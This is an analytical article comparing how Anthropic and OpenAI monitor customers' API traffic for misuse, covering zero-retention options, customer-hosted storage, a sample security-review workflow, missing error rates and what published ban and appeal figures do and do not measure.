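Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to customers' own internal business applications, and Amazon's terms end it on 31 December 2026. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but nobody keeps the text for later analysis. This is in some tension with the August risk report, which called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic may have judged that a bank's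 internal use was less risky than access by the general public.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the beta still requires customers to keep prompts and replies for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic software that makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. The Stack had reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, so anyone planning to use the system may want to confirm the period in the contract.

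*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by the technology journalist Abdullahi, lists uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers and the session data of Claude Managed Agents among the beta's exclusions. Leaving out the agents' session data is a significant gap, because long-running agents are one reason to monitor across requests.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
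|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in an option under development | customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | customer | customer |
| Length of the analysis window | not published | a rolling window of unstated length, with text stored for 30 days |
| What the provider receives | category and severity of the alert | an alert and monitoring metadata, without prompts or replies |
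| Who reviews a flag | customer investigates, but OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal | customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |

### How a case reaches the security team

Many companies already collect their security records in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which combines logins, network traffic and other events and raises alerts. Anthropic's flags can go into the same system. If a thief were using an access key that belongs to a bank's software team, for example, the bank could compare any flags on that key with its login and network records.

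1. The platform moves each prompt and reply into the bank's storage and deletes its temporary copy.
2. The monitoring software detects a suspicious pattern across the key's requests and creates a Safety Case. This record contains details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or replies.
3. The SIEM system collects the case from the bank's storage or through Anthropic's programming interface, and opens a ticket.
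4. A reviewer looks up the flagged transcripts and compares them with the bank's login and network records, which show that the requests came from an address no employee uses.
5. The bank cancels the key and reports the result to Anthropic. Abdullahi gives the time allowed for a response as seven calendar days.

The fourth step may be harder than it looks. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the stored safety records can include prompts, replies and the model's reasoning, but in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. A reviewer would probably need a separate, readable copy of the conversations with matching IDs, as when joining flags to an agent's log. A company should test this step before its first real case.

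A Safety Case also describes a pattern, so one case may cover three requests or 300. Counting cases together with flags on single exchanges would produce a total with no clear meaning.

### The arguments for and against keeping the text

The privacy argument against retention is that stored text can leak or people with no right to see it may read it. A law firm that has promised its clients confidentiality can avoid both risks at the provider if the provider keeps nothing. Anthropic responded in June by limiting access, logging every human view and deleting the text after a month. This reduces the risk of misuse by its staff, but it doesn't help a firm whose rules forbid an outside company to hold the text at all.

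Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that the access log customers can see records views by employees, but not by safety classifiers or abuse-detection software. Customers therefore can't use the log to count automated views.

Storing the text with the customer answers the objection to outside companies holding it, but the customer then has to store and protect it. "Zero retention" describes only what the provider keeps, and a bank that previously had it now has to pay to store and protect a month of its most sensitive prompts.

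The security argument for retention is that divided tasks and stolen keys are otherwise very hard to detect, and that customers are among the victims. Critics can accept this and still question how long the data is kept. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that this means 30 days. Anthropic could settle the question by comparing how much misuse the software catches with 7, 14 and 30 days of data, but its announcement didn't include such a comparison.

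Moving the review to the customer has advantages. In the invented example, a bank could quickly clear members of its own security team, whereas Anthropic would see only accounts asking about attacks. The arrangement works badly if the customer, or the administrator who handles the cases, is responsible for the misuse. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert, so a dishonest customer can't hide that a case exists, but Anthropic can't read the text to check the customer's explanation.

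OpenAI may penalise a customer based only on a flag's category and severity level. If the flag is wrong, the customer may have to disclose confidential text to get the decision reversed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had explained little about how it handles false positives.

Separate storage could also hide an operation that uses several customers' accounts. If a thief spread one attack over keys stolen from five banks, each bank's storage would hold only part of the evidence. Anthropic stresses the need to link data across accounts but does not explain in its announcement whether the software can link data held by different customers. Anthropic could compare the alerts it receives, but only if the activity at each bank was suspicious enough to trigger one.

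### Missing error rates

Neither company gave a detection rate or a false alarm rate when it announced its system. Even a low false alarm rate could create a lot of work. Suppose a bank has 5,000 accounts, the software checks each one daily, and 1 in 1,000 checks raises a false alarm. The bank would get 5 false cases a day, or about 150 a month. Reviewing them at an hour each would occupy about one full-time employee. If the bank had one real case a month, fewer than 1% of the cases flagged would be real. Overlapping windows could make this worse, because the same harmless pattern might raise an alarm several days in a row unless the software merges the cases.

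If reviewers record whether each case was real, after a few months the bank will know the precision of its alerts, but not how much misuse the software missed.

### What 1.45 million banned accounts measure

Companies do publish some totals for enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for July to December 2025:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | |
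| Appeals | 52,000 | 3.6% of bans |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 3.3% of appeals, 0.12% of bans |

The first figure counts how many times Anthropic decided to close an account. It does not count people who misused Claude for harmful purposes, because Anthropic also enforces its terms of service and could have banned someone only for using Claude from an unsupported country. A banned account may have been used to break the rules once or a thousand times, and one person may have had several accounts. The figure also leaves out the warnings and suspensions Anthropic issues.

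The total number of bans is particularly hard to interpret when misuse is spread over many accounts. Suppose one group runs 50 accounts and the provider detects only one. If the provider then gets better at linking accounts and finds the other 49, total bans rise from 1 to 50, although the group has done nothing new.

The appeal figures do not show how many bans were wrong. The 0.12% would be the share of wrong bans only if every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 47,000 of the 1.45 million would be mistakes. The true number could be lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, since a wrongly banned user may open another account instead. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from before July. An independent review of a random sample of bans would give a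 far better estimate. The figures also do not give a false positive rate or a miss rate, because they do not cover harmless accounts or undetected violators.

Other published totals use different units. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the same six months. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, count more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted since February 2024. A network may consist of many accounts, so comparing 40 networks with 1.45 million accounts does not show which company has more misuse or detects more of it.

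Customer-run review will make such totals less complete. If the bank with the stolen key cancels the key and keeps its account, Anthropic bans no account, so the total doesn't include the incident.
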